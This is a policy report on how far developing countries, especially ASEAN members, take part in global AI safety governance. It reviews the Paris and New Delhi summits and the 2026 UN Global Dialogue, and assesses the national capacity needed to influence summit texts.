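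Abungu and colleagues were too confident that countries like India would keep their access to the best chips. The American curbs in Southeast Asia make this less certain. After Washington tightened the rules on remote access, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance began to move money from Nvidia's chips to Chinese ones, according to Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026). If that continues, Chinese companies may have less reason to rent computing power in Johor, and Malaysia's government would have less influence over them.

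### People who rate the answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgements. Workers compare several answers to the same question and choose the best. Developers use these choices to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust the original model to give answers that the second model scores highly. In 2023 this was the leading method for making chatbots helpful and harmless, and some of the workers were in Kenya, Uganda and India. Abungu and colleagues report that labelling work in Kenya paid about $13 to $16 a day.

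They suggest that these countries could raise the minimum wage for such work, require psychological support and tax the industry. This would make feedback more expensive, which they hope would make very capable AI harder to build. They admit that rich AI companies might simply pay the higher price.

Human feedback is partly a safety measure, so if requiring better pay and counselling for workers made it more expensive, a company might do less safety training and release the model anyway. A contractor could also move the work from Kenya to Uganda unless both governments acted together. Better pay and counselling would still be good for the workers, and that is enough reason to require them.

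A government that threatened to withhold its workers' data labelling would probably have less leverage now than in 2023. Abungu and colleagues foresaw that feedback from other AI models might replace some human work, and developers now use it widely. Developers also train models on mathematics and programming tasks that a computer can mark, though people still do a lot of labelling.

### People who adapt open models

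The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so others can run and retrain it. Retraining can be cheap. One technique adjusts only a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. Small models can also learn from the answers of larger ones. Abungu and colleagues describe Vicuna, a chatbot whose makers trained an open model from Meta on 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT. Another model rated its answers at 92 percent of ChatGPT's quality, but closer tests of such imitators found that they copied ChatGPT's confident style more than its knowledge.

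Abungu and colleagues concluded that developers in India or Singapore could turn a powerful open model into a dangerous one. They propose that those governments require anyone who adapts the most advanced models to assess the risks, and to get official approval before release if the assessment finds a severe risk.

In 2023 the leading open models came from Meta. By late 2026 the best ones were Chinese, and they were some months behind the best closed models. Nobody can recall a model's weights after a company has published them, so the most important government for open models is now China's. But China was already invited to the Seoul summit, so its importance doesn't show that leaving other countries out makes AI safety worse.

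The rest of the claim has become broader. If retraining takes a modest number of chips and some skill, a group could do it in almost any country, including those with no AI industry. India's government could make a registered company file a risk assessment. It would have more trouble making a criminal gang comply, and Indian law would have no effect on a gang in Myanmar. This is the compliance problem again, and focusing on two or three important countries does not solve it.

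### Makers of multilateral rules

Abungu and colleagues base the paper's last claim on two past negotiations in which developing countries changed an international agreement by winning acceptance for their view of the problem.

At the time of the Paris climate conference in 2015, India was the world's third-largest carbon emitter and depended on coal. Its government argued that rich countries had caused most of the warming and had the most room to cut emissions, while poorer ones still needed to grow. Under the final agreement, developed countries should lead with absolute cuts across their economies, while developing countries are only encouraged to move towards such targets. Diplomats call this principle "common but differentiated responsibilities".

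The other case is about medicine. A 1994 trade agreement required World Trade Organization members to protect patents, including those on drugs, for at least 20 years. As AIDS spread, South Africa led other developing countries in arguing that public health mattered more than patents. A group of African governments, with Brazil, India and others, asked for a special meeting. In November 2001 the organisation's members declared that governments could issue compulsory licences, which allow another company to make a patented drug without the patent owner's consent. A 2003 decision let countries without adequate drug factories import medicines made under such licences.

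Both cases show that poorer countries can change international rules, but they have less to bargain with on AI. India's emissions mattered to everyone, and some developing countries could already make cheap generic drugs. Both negotiations also took place in bodies that worked by consensus, so the governments concerned could block a result, which a country not invited to an AI summit cannot do. India's effect on the climate agreement is hard to measure, because the principle it defended had been in the UN climate convention since 1992.

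Developing countries used their influence in both negotiations to win looser obligations for themselves, which complicates the argument that their presence improves safety. With AIDS drugs, this helped people get treatment, but a similar exemption from a rule on dangerous AI could allow what the rule was meant to prevent. Abungu and colleagues warn that if governments decide that highly capable AI is essential for development, they may support weaker international rules and relax their own laws on data and labour. They propose bringing these governments into the talks early and briefing officials thoroughly on the risks.

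### The objection that two countries control frontier AI

Inviting developing countries such as Rwanda may seem pointless if a few companies in the United States and China make the important decisions. Chesterman argues that a few firms in a few jurisdictions, under "a handful of men", hold the main control points of frontier AI (computing power, cloud services, model development and deployment). In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members made commitments for themselves but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of AI investment of $763 billion in the United States, $97 billion in China, and $46 billion in France and Germany together. If Washington and Beijing agreed to make their companies test whether each new model could help people make biological weapons, the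 world would be safer even if they had consulted no other government.

The best reply to the objection is that control of the frontier doesn't last. Adan notes that AI gets cheaper and that knowledge of how to build it spreads. Open models are only months behind, so a safeguard on closed models delays the point at which anyone can download a model with similar abilities. After that, other governments have to detect misuse, protect hospitals and arrest criminals. The objection is therefore right about rules for developing frontier models but much weaker about what happens after their release.

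### The objection that larger groups agree on less

Kerry and colleagues argue that broader groups have "narrower common ground" and that small, like-minded ones can move faster. The G7 began discussing AI in 2016 and passed the subject to the OECD, whose 2019 principles eventually gained the support of 44 countries. In 2023 the G7 agreed a code of conduct for advanced AI, and 49 other governments later joined a group that supports it. On this view, the quickest way to a global rule is to start with a few countries and add others. A paragraph on biological weapons would probably take much longer to negotiate if 190 governments could each ask for a change.

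That is a strong argument for drafting in small groups, but a weaker one for limiting them to rich countries. A group of ten could include India, Kenya and Indonesia. The small group at Seoul started the network of safety institutes, but its declaration was as voluntary as those of larger summits. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign at Paris, so leaving out developing countries would not have produced unanimity there.

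Broad agreements can also grow stronger. Chesterman notes that human rights law began with commitments that many countries accepted but that demanded little of them. But it took decades to develop, and Chesterman doubts there is as much time for AI.

### The objection that governments will ask for access

A developing country's government may use its seat to ask for chips, models and investment, and show little interest in safeguards. Kerry and colleagues observe that most countries with little AI see failing to use it as the existential risk. The New Delhi summit gives the objection some support. *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits* notes that the declaration stressed sovereignty and access to AI resources but set up no way to track whether governments kept their voluntary commitments. The civil society groups CCG and GNI also asked the UN dialogue to move beyond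 frontier risks, such as nuclear and biological ones, and prioritize cybersecurity, human rights and democracy.

Rich countries promote their AI industries too. According to Chesterman, many attendees described the Paris summit as more of a trade show than a forum for managing AI. A government that wants access will still want it if it isn't invited to a summit. Adan warns that excluded countries may turn to a rival group, and points to an AI study group that China announced within BRICS, a bloc of large emerging economies. Adan presents this partly as a loss of influence for the United States and the United Kingdom, which need not make anyone less safe. But it would be a safety problem if the two groups adopted incompatible rules and developers could choose the easier ones.

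The most useful reply is to tie access to safeguards. *Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager and colleagues, 2024) recommends giving more countries access to AI together with safety assurances that meet the security concerns of the leading states. For example, a developer could let a health ministry use a powerful model through a monitored service without handing over the weights, or a government could gain chips by agreeing to report large training runs. A government that cares mainly about growth would then have a reason to enforce a safety rule. The bargain would fail if nobody checked the reports, or if another supplier offered the same chips without conditions.

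### Who needs a seat

Fairness is a reason to give every state a seat when governments decide which harms matter most or write rules that will bind everyone, but it doesn't require including every state in a technical meeting on how to test a model. The need for compliance is another reason to include every state, mainly when the rules cover things that people can copy and use anywhere, such as biological design tools and open weights. The least interested government may matter more to the success of those rules than the most powerful one.

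If influence is the reason for inviting developing countries, only a few pivotal states qualify. China is one because of its open models, India because of its computing power and its weight in negotiations, and Malaysia because of its data centres. The list will change. AsiaOne quotes a property analyst who already sees more interest in Thailand as Malaysia's conditions get stricter. A summit concerned with where companies train models would therefore need to review its guest list every year rather than reuse an old one, as the Seoul hosts did.

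The need to understand local threats is mostly a reason to consult local experts, whether or not their governments attend summits. A Thai linguist or a Kenyan data worker can improve a safety test without a diplomat present, and could do so months before the next summit. The exception is confidential information on crime and cyberattacks. The agencies that hold it need a direct, permanent channel to their counterparts abroad.

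## Did the larger meetings of 2025 and 2026 close the gap?

The three large AI meetings after Seoul narrowed the gap in attendance, with many more developing countries taking part, but did much less to increase those countries' say on safety. The meetings were the Paris summit of February 2025, the New Delhi summit of February 2026 and the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Severe risks dropped out of the main outcome texts, and the harms that developing countries raise at home, such as fraud and job losses, rarely took their place.

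The UN General Assembly set up the Geneva meeting separately from the AI summits, so any member state could attend without a host's invitation. The United Nations says the next one will be in New York in May 2027.

### Attendance, signatures and texts

The counts of developing countries use the World Bank's income groups at the time of each meeting.

| | Paris summit | New Delhi summit | UN Dialogue, Geneva |
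|---|---|---|---|
| Governments present | No count of delegations; participants came from over 100 countries | 92 to 118, depending on the source | 163 |
| Countries that signed | 58 | 87 | None, as there was no text to sign |
| Developing countries among them | 18 | 39 | Does not apply |
| Chairs | France and India | India | El Salvador and Estonia |
| Drafting | Authors unknown; EU states approved the wording four days before the summit | Authors unknown; EU states had a nearly final draft nine days before adoption | The co-chairs were responsible for a summary |
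| Severe risks in the outcome | None named | None named | None in the four areas of agreement |

Press reports often say that Paris had 61 signatories. The Week calls them all "nations" but includes the African Union. The list published by Canada's prime minister has 58 countries, so organisations probably account for most of the difference.

The New Delhi figure of 88 was correct when India announced it. But News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from India's public broadcaster, shows that this total also combines countries and international organisations. A slightly later list, which India's embassy in Belgrade posted with the AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration, has 89 entries: 87 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*,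 from an Indian government information site, gives a later total of 91.

Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* puts 75 percent of the New Delhi signatories in the Global South and 35 percent in the Global North, but these figures add up to 110 percent. By the World Bank's measure, 39 of the 87 countries on the embassy's list, or 45 percent, were developing. That is up from a third at Seoul, but rich countries were still in the majority, even though India held the summit largely on behalf of poorer ones.

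The figure of 163 country delegations at Geneva comes from the co-chairs' summary, as reported by CADE, a civil society alliance on digital policy, in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Other counts vary widely. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries, while Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives 2,200 participants from over 100 countries.

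The figures probably differ partly because they measure different things. On the first afternoon, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the UN's digital agency, said she thought 170 countries had picked up their badges, according to the UN transcript *AI opportunities and implications*. Researchers and company employees can pick up badges too, so a country can have people at a meeting without sending a delegation. The figure of 163 is the most useful because it is a count of delegations and comes from the organizers. It is about five in six UN members.

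### The Paris statement

The Paris statement included more of developing countries' concerns than the New Delhi text did a year later. Its signatories wanted wider access to AI to reduce digital divides, good effects on jobs, and innovation without a few companies controlling the market. They also promised to keep working on the risks AI poses to reliable information. Job losses and disinformation were among the main risks African governments had listed seven months before the Paris statement.

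On severe risks, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They did not mention biological or chemical weapons, or AI that evades human oversight. Their statement also does not contain the thresholds the Seoul ministers had agreed to work on.

One concern of developing countries, environmental harm, did get its own organisation. Research ICT Africa describes a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI, launched in Paris with 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and eleven governments. This counts as a safety result in the wide sense, because the African Union's strategy puts environmental harm in its first category of risks. However, eight of the eleven governments were from rich countries, and the other three were India, Kenya and Morocco.

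### The New Delhi declaration

India was the first developing country to host one of the summits, and it gave other developing countries a part in the preparations. Brazil and Japan co-chaired the working group on safe and trusted AI, according to Transformer, and Rwanda co-chaired the one on human capital. Co-chairs participate more than signatories because they can help set the agenda.

The safety group planned a global governance framework for AI and a "trusted AI commons", a shared collection of tools for tasks such as testing models and reducing bias. The declaration mentions the commons and a voluntary guidance note to go with it, but not the framework. There were few details of the framework even a week before the summit, so it is unclear whether governments rejected it or the group never finished it.

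In the declaration's section on secure and trusted AI, the governments recognised the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and suitable policies. The word "risk" does not appear in the declaration. It doesn't mention fraud, misinformation, discrimination or job losses either, although it has a passage on teaching workers new skills. It also doesn't mention languages, even though one of the summit's organisers had complained that developers test most models mainly in English.

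India's government could not have lost these subjects in a last-minute compromise at the summit. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a revised draft that reached EU member states on 10 February, six days before the summit opened. The adopted version differs from it only in small corrections, such as the spelling of "complementarity". An earlier draft must have existed, and it might show whether a government had proposed stronger wording on safety and who took it out.

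Research ICT Africa calls the declaration's governance commitments "minimal and operationally thin". It also regrets that governments formed a new coalition in Paris but not in New Delhi. The seven initiatives that came with the declaration are voluntary, and for most of them the governments only "take note" of the work. That wording is weak even for a summit text, since a government can take note of something without supporting it.

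### What the companies promised in New Delhi

Companies made two voluntary commitments at the summit that were closer to developing countries' concerns than anything in the declaration. They promised to share statistics on how people use their models, and to improve their tests of how well the models work in different languages and cultures.

Anthropic already published usage data of the kind the organisers wanted. To produce it, a company strips names from a large sample of conversations, sorts them by task and publishes the totals. If Indonesia's labour ministry saw that requests for help with bookkeeping had tripled in a year, it could offer bookkeepers retraining before employers laid them off. A week before the summit, Abhishek Singh, the Indian official seeking the data, told Transformer that getting companies to agree was still a "work in progress".

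The data would probably be less useful for anticipating the job losses that worry the Philippines most. When a bank in Chicago replaces a call centre in Manila with a chatbot, the bank and its customers use the model in the United States. The figures for the Philippines would not change, and the first sign there might be the end of the call centre's contract. The ministry in Manila could see the change coming only if a company published figures by industry as well as by country.

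The promise on languages could cover tests of whether a model gives correct and useful answers in, say, Javanese, or tests of whether it still refuses dangerous requests in that language. Companies have a commercial reason to run the first kind, but the second matters more for preventing fraud. If the companies report only on usefulness, they could keep their promise without finding the gaps in their safeguards.

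The choice of test data also matters. In Geneva, Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, an American research and campaign group, recalled that people from the global majority had often made up less than 5 percent of an AI benchmark. Developers thought they were making progress because their systems scored well on data that left most people out.

Unlike the companies' commitments at Seoul, neither promise limits which models a company may release.

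### Who was missing in New Delhi

Lillian Nalwoga, writing for the African digital policy group CIPESA, argues that African voices were largely absent from the summit's high-level sessions. By her account, only two African heads of state attended, those of Mauritius and Seychelles, along with ministers from Rwanda, Kenya, Egypt and Togo. She counts eleven African endorsements of the declaration and suggests that the organisers either did not consult African governments enough or chose an agenda that did not suit them.

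The embassy's list has twelve African countries, four times as many as signed at Seoul, so by that measure African participation had improved a great deal. But twelve is fewer than a quarter of the continent's 54 countries, and Nigeria and South Africa, two of its largest economies, are not on the list. Togo isn't either, although it sent a minister. Nalwoga's two explanations are both plausible, and she adds a third, that African governments have little money for regular travel to global meetings.

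Although a developing country in Asia hosted the summit, only five of ASEAN's eleven members endorsed the declaration: Cambodia, Indonesia, Myanmar, the Philippines and Singapore. Thailand and Vietnam, which had both attended the Paris summit, are not on the list of endorsers, and neither is Malaysia.

Civil society groups could easily attend the India summit but had little say in its decisions. An estimated 50,000 people came to the main venue, according to Devex's *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit* (2026), and some speakers missed their own panels because of queues and traffic. Many delegates said the best conversations took place at private dinners in nearby hotels. Rachel Adams of the Global Center on AI Governance called the lack of civil society engagement a "democratic deficiency".

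A better-organised summit might have changed little, because the wording of the declaration was almost final before the summit began. Groups that wanted to influence it had to reach the drafters in January or earlier. Members of the Global South Alliance, a civil society coalition, wrote to the organisers to ask for more meaningful and diverse participation, but nothing in the declaration suggests that their letter had any effect.

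### What developing countries said about safety in Geneva

The Geneva meeting is the best evidence of what developing countries say about safety when they can speak, because the UN published transcripts. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, made safety the first of four priorities in his opening speech and asked for "common baselines for frontier systems", according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI was one of the meeting's four themes.

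The organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions in the months before the meeting. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The published result does not separate rich governments from poor ones, so it is weak evidence about developing countries.

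The safety session, which a minister from Costa Rica co-chaired, was largely about "interoperability", or making different countries' rules work together so that, for example, a regulator in Brazil could accept safety test results from Japan. Five of the ten governments that spoke from the floor were from developing countries: Bangladesh, Brazil, Ethiopia, Pakistan and South Africa. The United Nations' transcript of the session, *Thematic discussion 3*, shows how differently the five approached the subject.

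Pakistan's delegate made the most developed argument. The delegate said that a few states and companies set the standards for trustworthy AI through safety institutes in which most of the world has no say, so developing countries have to accept assurances of safety that they cannot check. Pakistan therefore wanted AI safety to include the ability to test and evaluate AI, supported by shared tools and pooled experts. For example, if a hospital in Lahore buys a foreign diagnostic system, the regulator should be able to find out whether it works on Pakistani patients without relying on the seller's word.

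Bangladesh's delegate gave the longest list of dangers, including opaque decisions, cyberattacks, poisoned training data, misinformation and deepfake abuse of women and children. Bangladesh also wanted binding legal obligations, which none of the AI summits has produced. Brazil's delegate called for independent audits and for humans to keep final control over decisions that AI affects, such as those on credit or healthcare. South Africa's delegate named bias, misinformation and cybersecurity, and noted the spread of AI into defence. Ethiopia's delegate supported safe AI in general terms but named no particular harm, and spoke mostly about cooperation between different systems of rules.

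No Southeast Asian government spoke from the floor in that session. Vietnam was on the speakers' list but did not speak, and neither did at least six other listed countries: Austria, Botswana, Bulgaria, Iran, Oman and Togo. Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand spoke in the next plenary.

Of the 26 national governments that spoke in that plenary, 17 were from developing countries, 11 of them African. No developing country spoke in the leaders' session at Seoul. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* records that the ministers spent most of their time in Geneva asking for computing power, electricity, skills and money. Indonesia's minister, Meutya Hafid, said that governance must go beyond managing risk and described her country's principle as "capacity before compliance".

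That phrase may partly be a request to postpone safety. But Hafid also reported that Indonesia had already adopted a strict safety rule to keep children under 16 off high-risk digital platforms. Platforms had reportedly closed five million accounts in five months. Indonesia's government seems willing to regulate a harm it can see and has the means to act on.

Malawi's minister said his country has to meet the same standards as everyone else without the money, power supply or experts to do so, and must "accept unacceptable risks or be left behind". For such a government, capacity and safety are hard to separate. Urvashi Aneja, founder of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, made a similar point in Geneva, calling the lack of oversight capacity one of the least-discussed AI divides, according to eTrade for all.

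Other ministers named particular harms. Pakistan's spoke of job displacement and biased systems, Mali's of discrimination, and Namibia's of AI making violence against women easier. Thailand's minister said his country already used AI against scam operations, and offered to let other governments try out their rules there. The South Centre, a think tank run jointly by developing countries' governments, called AI "first and foremost a development issue" in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), but the last of its seven requests was for a real part in setting safety approaches and evaluations.

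No government speaking in that plenary or from the floor of the safety session named biological or chemical weapons, whether it was a richer country such as Germany, Japan or the United Kingdom, or a poorer one such as Malawi. Only the lead writer of the International AI Safety Report and, less directly, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, raised biological weapons. Several ministers referred loosely to loss of control. Thailand's, for example, asked whether countries could embrace AI while remaining in control of it.

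*UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's digital technology office (ODET), lists four areas where the co-chairs found emerging agreement: AI's promise for development when governments weigh it against the risks; the divides in infrastructure and skills; human rights and the protection of children; and the need for cooperation. Child protection is the only specific safety concern among them. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society coalitions had wanted the co-chairs' summary to include red lines against mass surveillance, social scoring and AI that adds to chemical, biological or nuclear threats. One of those coalitions was the Global South Alliance, so some groups from developing countries were asking for action on severe risks even though their governments were not.

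Participants had an equal right to attend but not an equal chance to speak. Geetha Raju of the Centre for Responsible AI, at an Indian Institute of Technology, could not get a visa in time, so a colleague read her statement on reporting AI incidents. The plenary also ran out of time, and the chair apologised to the governments still waiting to speak.

### Did inclusion dilute safety?

From Seoul to New Delhi, the number of signatories more than tripled, while the wording on severe risks shrank and then disappeared. The increase in signatories may have caused this. Transformer argues that the small groups at Bletchley and Seoul achieved concrete commitments, and that later summits became less able to do so as they broadened. Lucia Velasco of the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative asked what incentive an AI superpower would have to discuss national security with a country far behind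 it in AI. If it has little, the presence of newcomers could keep sensitive subjects out of a meeting even if none of them objected.

The other reading is that hosts and major powers had already lost interest in safety, without developing countries asking them to change the subject. Paris is the best test of this, because its host was a rich country that had attended both earlier summits. Transformer itself blames the French president, Emmanuel Macron, for dropping the focus on safety. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

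The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement for different reasons, so their refusals are less useful as evidence than they seem. The United States objected to heavy regulation. Britain complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security, which suggests it wanted more on some severe risks. Days later, though, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The international network of institutes has since dropped "safety" from its name too, and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

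Both governments then endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which has even less about safety. At that summit, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI and argued that focusing on safety held back competition, Devex reports. A declaration that his government could sign would have included little about safety even with 27 signatories instead of 87.

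The New Delhi text left out fraud, job losses and weak safeguards in local languages, which should have appeared if developing countries had reshaped the agenda around their own idea of safety. It did include access to AI, which many of these countries had asked for, and voluntary measures led by industry, which suited Washington. Including developing countries probably helped to move the emphasis towards development, but it doesn't explain why almost every kind of harm disappeared. The two readings are hard to separate completely in New Delhi because India was both the host and a developing country with its own reasons to promote AI.

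Some rich governments still care about severe risks but increasingly discuss them outside the large meetings. France's delegate in Geneva said that companies were withdrawing models as too dangerous to release, and that the G7 had taken up the issue at its summit in Evian. Germany's minister announced a national institute for AI safety and security that would join European and international networks. Developing countries have gained seats mainly at the large meetings, and few of them belong to the groups where much of the work on frontier models continues.

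Velasco and her co-authors propose making that division official, with a core group of leading AI countries and companies working on the safety of advanced AI and a broader track on how AI can serve the public. This would protect the technical talks from a crowded agenda. It would also leave Pakistan's complaint unanswered, because countries in the broader track would still have to trust safety tests that they didn't help design and couldn't check.

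## What capacity would Southeast Asian and other developing states need?

To influence a summit text, a government needs a few people who can spot a problem in the draft, find evidence for a change, win over other ministries and argue for it abroad. It does not need to build frontier models. In Southeast Asia, Singapore has such a team and five other countries have parts of one. ASEAN's members agreed in October 2025 to share some of the work through a regional safety network, but the network had probably not started operating by early December 2026.

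### The work behind one sentence

Suppose the next host sends its draft eight weeks before the summit to Selat, the invented country whose two officials had nine days to answer an earlier draft. One sentence reads, "Participants will accept safety test results from recognised institutes."

Before a government agrees in a summit statement to accept safety institutes' test results, an official has to work out what it would be promising. She needs to know that a safety test consists of a set of requests to a model, a method of scoring the answers and a judgement about which score is good enough. She then needs to ask which languages the institutes test in. If nobody has tested the models in her country's national language, the government would be promising to accept results that don't cover most of its citizens. She could learn enough to ask that question in a few months, without knowing how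 to train a model.

Next she needs evidence. A university laboratory sends three models 200 requests for help committing fraud, in English and in the national language. The models refuse 95 percent of the English requests but only 70 percent of those in the national language. Selat now has a finding that the host's experts can check, so it is harder to dismiss than a minister's worry.

Other parts of government then have to agree. The central bank likes the change, but the trade ministry fears it will put off a cloud company that is considering a data centre, and the police refuse to let case files leave the country. A lawyer points out that a company could quote the word "accept" against Selat's own regulator. Someone senior has to settle these objections within a fortnight.

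The diplomats call their counterparts in Indonesia, Brazil and Kenya to look for support. They prefer tests "in every language in which the developer offers the model", and their fallback is "in several widely spoken languages". They have to know that the fallback is worthless to Selat if the tests don't include Selat's language. After the summit, someone has to repeat the test, send the results to the other governments and notice if nobody is acting on the sentence.

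The working days below are rough guesses for this one change.

| Step | Main skill | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the draft | Knowing how AI tests work | 5 |
| Gathering evidence | Testing, statistics, the national language | 30 |
| Agreement between ministries | Coordination, with a senior official's backing | 15 |
| Legal check | International and administrative law | 5 |
| Negotiation | Diplomacy, with enough technical knowledge to judge wording | 15 |
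| Follow-up over a year | Testing and record-keeping | 60 |

The total is 130 days, more than half of one person's working year. Only 15 of those days are spent on negotiation, so a government that pays for little more than a delegate's flight covers a small part of the work. To change three or four sentences while its officials also did their ordinary work, a country would probably need six to eight people.

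### What Southeast Asian governments have

Chua and colleagues' inventory, updated in June 2025, is still the most detailed for the region. They put Singapore well ahead and call Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam "fast followers". All six had published a national AI strategy and had adopted, or nearly adopted, broad voluntary rules. Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Timor-Leste had no national strategy. The table uses their inventory, with some later changes added.

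| Country | What it has | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Rules on generative AI, a safety institute, a dedicated AI policy body | None comparable with its neighbours' |
| Indonesia | National strategy, completed UNESCO readiness assessment | Uneven data, weak cybersecurity, poor rural infrastructure |
| Malaysia | National strategy, large data centres, an AI bill and a safety institute in preparation | Unclear division of work between agencies |
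| Philippines | National strategy, early state-backed safety research | Low pay for specialists, patchy voluntary rules |
| Thailand | National strategy, work on generative AI, early state-backed safety research | Overlapping agencies, policy that can change with the government |
| Vietnam | General AI law, early state-backed safety research | Little experience at the AI summits |
| Brunei | Personal data law, draft AI guidelines | No national strategy, very few staff |
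| Cambodia | First steps on data protection | No national strategy, little data in Khmer |
| Laos | UNESCO assessment under way | No national strategy, weak infrastructure, little data in Lao |
| Myanmar | Some contact with ASEAN's technical work | Civil war, no general data protection law |
| Timor-Leste | ASEAN membership since October 2025 | No general data protection law, weak infrastructure |

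The UNESCO assessment is a questionnaire that helps a government find gaps in its laws, skills and institutions. Completing it is useful preparation, but doesn't fill those gaps.

Law has changed most since the inventory. In mid-2025, Chua and colleagues found the region's governments wary of broad, binding AI laws, but Vietnam's National Assembly passed such a law that December, and it took effect in March 2026. Malaysia's planned law would regulate both developers of AI systems and the organisations that deploy them (The Star, *AI ecosystem to get new legal framework*, 2026). The digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, expected to bring it to parliament by the first quarter of 2027 (The Star, *AI Governance Bill expected by early 2027, says Gobind*, 2026).

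Malaysia is also developing a national AI safety institute, which would test systems, study their risks and write safety standards. Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026) reports that the planned law would require a system for reporting AI incidents, which the digital ministry would run with the ministries for health and for women and families. One concern is that children may become emotionally dependent on chatbots. If the plan works, Malaysia's officials will have their own incident records to take to a summit and experience in reaching agreement among three ministries.

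Writing a national AI law helps prepare officials to review international drafts, because someone who has had to define a "high-risk" system will notice a bad definition in another text. In the short run, though, the same few people have to do both jobs.

#### Staff

Chua and colleagues blame low wages and a lack of training routes for the shortage of AI specialists in countries such as the Philippines. Someone who can test language models can usually earn more from a foreign company, perhaps without leaving Manila. The shortage is most damaging when a ministry needs to gather evidence or follow up on a summit text.

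Negotiators seem to be less scarce. On 14 November 2026, ministers from ASEAN countries signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which covers areas including online trade, data flows, cybersecurity and cooperation on AI. Unlike the summit texts, it is legally binding. The talks had been due to end in 2025, and Chua and colleagues reported that the countries' different levels of readiness had slowed them, but officials still agreed on a long and technical text. Most of their negotiating experience is probably in trade and economic ministries, while digital ministries tend to handle the AI summits.

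#### Data

A ministry will struggle to argue for a paragraph on fraud in a summit declaration if it doesn't know how many people have lost money to voice-cloning scams. Indonesia's sensible plan to standardise government data, Satu Data ("One Data"), lost momentum because agencies carried it out unevenly. Khmer, Lao and Burmese have relatively little digital text for training and testing models, and the region's smaller languages have even less.

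#### Computing power

ASEAN opened its first shared supercomputer to researchers from all its member states in 2026. It can do 4.2 million billion calculations a second (4.2 petaflops), according to the chair's statement from the May summit (ASEAN, 2026).

The leaders did not specify the kind of calculation, which makes a large difference. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, reaches about one petaflop in the low-precision arithmetic common in AI, but less than a tenth of that in the high-precision arithmetic often used to rate supercomputers. The machine is therefore equivalent to between four and about sixty of these chips. Sixty would be enough to run and test large open-weight models, but far too few to train a frontier model. Four would limit researchers to fairly small models.

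A delegation can manage with either. Testers can reach closed models over the internet and pay for what they use, as any customer does.

#### Cybersecurity

Other governments are unlikely to share confidential test results with a ministry that can't protect them. Indonesia has had particular trouble with data security, including a ransomware attack on its national data centre in 2024.

Cybersecurity is also the area where ASEAN has built the most capacity. Its regional emergency response team, launched in Singapore in October 2024, lets members share information about attacks, and officials can train at two regional centres, one run with Japan and the other with Singapore. ASEAN also has a joint cybersecurity strategy for 2026 to 2030. The response team and training centres already bring together people who handle sensitive information, so they may be a better starting point for sharing information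 about AI incidents than a new organisation.

#### Continuity

Chua and colleagues warn that Thailand's policies are vulnerable to changes of government. Regional policies are similarly vulnerable because the ASEAN chair changes every year. Malaysia made the safety network a priority in 2025. The Philippines, which took over in 2026, had said it would propose regional AI rules, but by May its main AI proposal was a centre offering small businesses tools, training and computing power. The economic part of the chair's statement that month, which includes digital policy, does not mention the safety network.

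Singapore will chair ASEAN in 2027, with deeper integration and wider partnerships as its theme (Xinhua, *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines*, 2026). Its plans include shared AI tools and easier movement of data between countries (Baharudin, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*, 2026). These aims are reasonable but mainly about using AI.

A binding agreement should survive a change of chair more easily. Sources differ slightly on when the digital economy agreement takes effect. ASEAN's secretariat expects early 2027 (Xinhua, *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines*, 2026), while *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes* (Ranosa-Joshi, 2026) gives 180 days after signing, which would be mid-May.

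Singapore's government can make its own proposals for international AI rules as well as respond to other people's drafts. In September 2026 its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the United Nations that countries needed common rules and testing standards for AI, and possibly a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). A minister needs experienced staff to make such a proposal and answer questions about it. As far as the public record shows, none of the five fast followers has yet made as ambitious a proposal at the UN.

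### ASEAN's guides and its safety network

ASEAN began with voluntary guidance, adopting a guide to AI governance and ethics in 2024, then a supplement on generative AI and a "responsible AI" roadmap for 2025 to 2030. The guides save small governments a lot of drafting, and Brunei's officials used parts of the first one in their own guide. But the ASEAN guides are mainly for organisations that develop or use AI, so they are less helpful to a diplomat who has a week to comment on a paragraph about frontier models.

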